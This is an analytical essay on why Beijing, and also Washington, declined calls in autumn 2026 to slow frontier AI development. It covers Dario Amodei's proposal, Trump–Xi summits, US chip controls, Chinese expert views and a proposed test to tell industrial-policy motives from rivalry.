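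In the political cases, Beijing did not wait for an accident. It moved against Ant Group and Didi because powerful companies might weaken its authority. If leaders saw an advanced model as a rival for control of the country, and not just as a faulty product, they might be willing to act on a forecast of harm. So far, the security agencies have described AI mainly as a tool that hostile people could use.

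### What Beijing could do and what it would choose

The cases leave little doubt that Beijing can impose a costly limit. It froze nuclear approvals within five days and kept them frozen after its own inspectors had found nothing seriously wrong. It also closed most of a $100 billion industry to investors in a weekend. Growth targets and local interests did not prevent these measures.

Beijing's power to stop an activity is less certain when the activity doesn't need a permit. Nuclear plants and robotaxis needed permission in advance, so officials could stop new ones by not approving them. Training an AI model needs no licence, so the government would have to create a licensing requirement and then enforce it. Its warnings against overbuilding data centres show how uneven its control can be.

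Beijing's willingness to restrain AI is much harder to judge. The leadership has accepted heavy losses in an industry it didn't prize, a long delay in one where it was ahead of schedule, and a three-month pause in one where it faced an American competitor. It has never publicly given up a lead, or a chance of one, in a technology that it thinks will decide national power. It came closest with its April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, which it later softened.

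China's leaders could still agree to restrain AI development, even without a precedent. They have not yet seen a Chinese model cause a disaster, and they have not said that they expect one to. Beijing's record before the Fukushima accident in March 2011 also gave little reason to expect that it would halt nuclear approvals for 19 months.

Stronger evidence would be a Chinese model that regulators held back for many months because of what it could do, while American companies kept releasing theirs.

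## Industrial policy or rivalry as the reason for refusing to slow down

In autumn 2026 prominent Americans publicly asked China to help slow frontier AI, and Beijing declined. This case bears more directly on restraint than any from another industry, because the request concerned frontier models. But the refusal alone doesn't explain why Beijing declined. China's leaders may have been protecting commitments they had made at home, or they may have distrusted the United States.

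### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's reply

On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed. Amodei wanted the United States and China to accept a "speed limit" on AI development, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

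In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to hold China back. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and supported continued export controls on advanced chips and stronger measures against distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Chinese readers therefore saw the idea of joint restraint alongside a case for containing China.

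Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. Several reports, including Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), treated Beijing's response as a refusal, but Guo's words were narrower than that. He had been asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, and in the quoted reply he didn't discuss how fast anyone should train models. He called for "open and inclusive development" of AI but mentioned no Chinese plan or growth target.

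State media attacked American motives more directly. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the front-runners were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper noted that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares and had signed contracts for more than $180 billion of computing power. In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so.

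Some people outside China were just as suspicious of the proposal. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called it regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that protect them from competitors.

### Two summits and a dialogue that may not have met

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI. The last official dialogue took place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

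ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that when the two leaders met again in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold the dialogue in November. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, but neither leader agreed to slow its development.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). So both governments have at least been preparing to discuss testing before release, the mildest form of restraint. A week later, neither had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes'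 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

The leaders met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on its risks (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Bessent gave the only specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

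It isn't clear whether the promised dialogue has taken place. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays an early December report in the South China Morning Post that the dialogue's status was unclear and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

In public, Xi has sounded more open to cooperation on AI safety than Trump has. He risked little by doing so, because as long as Washington opposed binding rules, he could call for cooperation without accepting a limit on Chinese laboratories.

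### "Development is paramount"

By the end of November, the American companies asking others to slow down had slowed their own work a little. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

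Chinese experts responded on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Gao opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

Gao also made an exception, saying that restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. That exception could be large. The panel agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. A regulator who feared that such systems might acquire new goals could use Gao's test to justify conditions on training them.

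The other speakers weren't all opposed to limits either. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but he also called for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation. Civil aviation is a demanding standard, since regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

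All three are influential, but they are advisers and academics, and their remarks don't amount to a government decision.

### Four kinds of reason

People in China gave four main reasons for not slowing down.

Growth and the right to develop come up in Guo's call for inclusive development and in Gao's slogan. The slogan is weaker evidence for the influence of industrial policy than it looks, because Gao was talking about developing AI, not the economy. Neither man cited AI Plus, the five-year plan or jobs. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, came closer to claiming a right, arguing that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone.

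Distrust of American motives was the most common theme. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that safety tests and outside audits would slow newcomers more than the leading companies, which can afford them. His objection applies to the mildest form of restraint as well as to a halt.

A third reason is that China is still catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, says Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the technological balance of power. On that view, China would be slowing down just as the chance was opening.

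The last reason is doubt about the danger. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that American laboratories have so much computing power that they may perceive risks Chinese developers can't. He suggested that Chinese developers might therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, but added that China had to balance development against risk. Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, also quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who agrees that people in American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things.

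Xu's premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Chinese experts can learn about dangerous behaviour without reproducing it. China's AI safety framework, for example, drew on industry reports of such behaviour. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it would gain from faster training.

These reasons are hard to reconcile. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and presents American calls for a slowdown as a sign of nerves. Xu thinks Chinese laboratories may be too far behind to notice the danger. Both could be right if the gap is much wider for models that American companies haven't released. Still, they give opposite views of the gap as reasons to reject a slowdown, which suggests that the objection doesn't depend much on the gap's size.

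### Public refusals and private views

Public statements probably make Beijing look more united than it is. An official gains nothing by agreeing in public with an American executive who wants to keep chips from China, and a government about to start talks has reason not to make concessions beforehand. Global Times also chooses which analysts to quote.

Zhuang found that some influential advisers have privately shown interest in a slowdown. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan and now works at the advisory firm DGA, says Xi wants a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. He describes Chinese safety researchers as very concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The security minister's September essay also expressed concern about the risks of AI, although it did not propose slowing down.

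Private remarks can mislead as well. An adviser may tell a foreign visitor what the visitor hopes to hear, and the people most worried about frontier AI don't decide whether to slow down. The terms Beijing would accept in a negotiation would be better evidence than public or private statements.

### What each explanation predicts

The four reasons lead to different expectations about what would change Beijing's answer.

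| Main reason for refusing | What should change the answer | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to growth and AI leadership | Lower targets, or compensation for places that lose investment | A verifiable American limit |
| Distrust of American motives | An American limit that China can check | Lower Chinese targets |
| Catching up | Parity, or a limit that allows China to reach it | A deal that preserves the current gap |
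| Doubt about the danger | An accident, or alarming results from a Chinese model | Fair terms alone |

If China refuses to slow down because of its development commitments, it can be expected to reject even a verifiable deal on equal terms, because limits on American AI would not help the Chinese economy grow. The 2017 promise to lead the world in AI is an exception, since it would be easier to keep if a deal held American laboratories back.

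If rivalry drives China's refusal to slow down, parity with the United States or a credible American limit should make Beijing more willing to accept limits of its own. Doubt about the danger is a separate obstacle, because leaders who don't believe a model is dangerous have little reason to limit it, however fair the terms.

Amodei's proposal could not test these predictions. The head of a company can't commit the United States to a slowdown, and by 14 September Trump had rejected the idea too. Congressman Ro Khanna, who asked Chinese laboratories that week to help control the pace of frontier AI development, couldn't commit the country either. Amodei also wanted to keep the chip controls, so the terms weren't equal.

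The form of the limit also matters. Suppose American models are six months ahead and both countries agree to improve at half their previous speed. The gap in capability would stay the same, but China would need twelve months to reach today's American level. If both countries instead agreed to cap capability at that level, Chinese laboratories could catch up in six months. A government worried mainly about falling behind should dislike the speed limit much more than the cap.

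The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI also don't show whether industrial policy or rivalry is behind the refusal to slow down. They weaken Ma's prediction that no company would slow down, but they were short and voluntary, and China had no way to verify them. Either motive could therefore explain Gao's refusal, which came two days after the date Faisal gives for the announcements.

### Chip controls as a cause of their own

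American chip controls give Beijing a reason not to slow down that has little to do with its industrial plans. The controls keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power, which strengthens China's wish to catch up, and they make American talk of safety harder to trust. As Beijing sees it, the United States has already limited Chinese AI without accepting a limit itself.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Disputes over chips remained unresolved after the summit, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen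 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

If Beijing ever capped large training runs at home, the restriction on overseas rental could make it harder for Chinese laboratories to evade the cap by renting chips abroad. American officials would then be unintentionally helping to enforce a Chinese safety limit.

Bessent also said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry. He has an interest in making the controls look successful, but the claim fits Beijing's ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres. If catching up in AI as fast as possible outweighed everything else, Chinese laboratories would presumably buy every H200 they could. In this case, China's industrial commitment to chip independence is probably slowing its development of frontier AI.

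Beijing may regard this as a temporary sacrifice that will help it race better later. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls could leave China with a larger chip industry that needs customers, which would add another domestic interest opposed to restraint.

### Washington refused as well

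The United States government rejected a slowdown in the same week that China did. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The next day Mike Johnson, speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would mean losing America's competitive edge over China.

The US government refused to slow down without any equivalent of AI Plus or cadre evaluation, so a government can evidently refuse without commitments like China's. China's leaders face the same rivalry, and they might well have refused in 2026 even if the State Council had never issued an AI plan.

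The comparison with America is imperfect because private investment also makes it harder for America to slow down. Its companies have committed enormous sums to data centres, and investors expect a return. America's refusal therefore shows that a government can refuse to slow down without state planning, but it can't show that rivalry was the only cause.

The United States leads in AI, yet its officials gave the need to stay ahead as their reason for refusing to slow down. This casts doubt on the idea that rivalry makes only the country that is behind refuse. China might likewise reach parity and then decide that it wanted a lead. A credible limit on the American side is therefore a more promising way to change Beijing's answer than parity alone.

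### Whether the two causes can be separated

A sceptic could reply that plans and rivalry are the same cause. The 2017 plan presented AI as a field of international competition. Planners want more computing power and home-grown chips partly because of American controls, and they value growth partly because it pays for national power. If Beijing wrote its commitments in order to compete, commitments and competition aren't separate reasons for its refusal to slow down.

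This is a good account of where the plans came from, and it probably explains why Chinese officials rarely distinguish the two motives. But the motives can still separate later. If the United States accepted a strict limit on frontier training and let China verify it, indebted Chinese cities would still need customers for their computing centres. That interest would outlast the rivalry that helped create it, although it depends more on people using AI than on new models.

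The demand for ever more capable models is more closely tied to the rivalry. A deal would not end it, since leaders might still want better models for science and growth. But they could no longer argue that China must keep training because America does.

The sceptic's point can even support a deal. If the plans exist mainly to help China compete, they would lose part of their purpose under a trustworthy limit on both countries, and the State Council could revise them without appearing to give way.

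On the evidence so far, rivalry explains more of the refusal than development commitments do. Speakers from China complained far more about American motives than about lost growth. The American government also refused, though it has no such commitments, and most of China's numerical AI targets don't require new frontier models. This judgement covers only one episode, in which nobody offered Beijing a fair bargain. It would look wrong if Beijing turned down a fair bargain for economic reasons.

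### An offer that would tell them apart

A useful test would need the American government to offer a limit on its own laboratories, with a common ceiling and some way for China to check compliance. It would also have to say what would happen to the chip controls. Beijing's objections would then be informative:

- If negotiators argued mainly about inspections, distrust would be the likeliest obstacle.
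- If they wanted a higher ceiling or more chips first, they would probably be trying to catch up.
- If they asked for exemptions for favoured firms or regions, or for a delay until after 2030, domestic commitments would look more important.
- If they asked for proof that the models were dangerous, the incident channel could help, provided that Beijing believed what Washington sent through it.

Negotiators can disguise one objection as another, so a single round of talks wouldn't settle whether China is refusing to slow down because of industrial policy or rivalry. But Beijing would find it harder to keep objecting to inspections if Washington accepted the inspections it had asked for.

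Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could show some progress there without slowing AI development, by naming the people who will run the incident channel and agreeing on which incidents each side must report. Gong called for much the same steps in Hong Kong.
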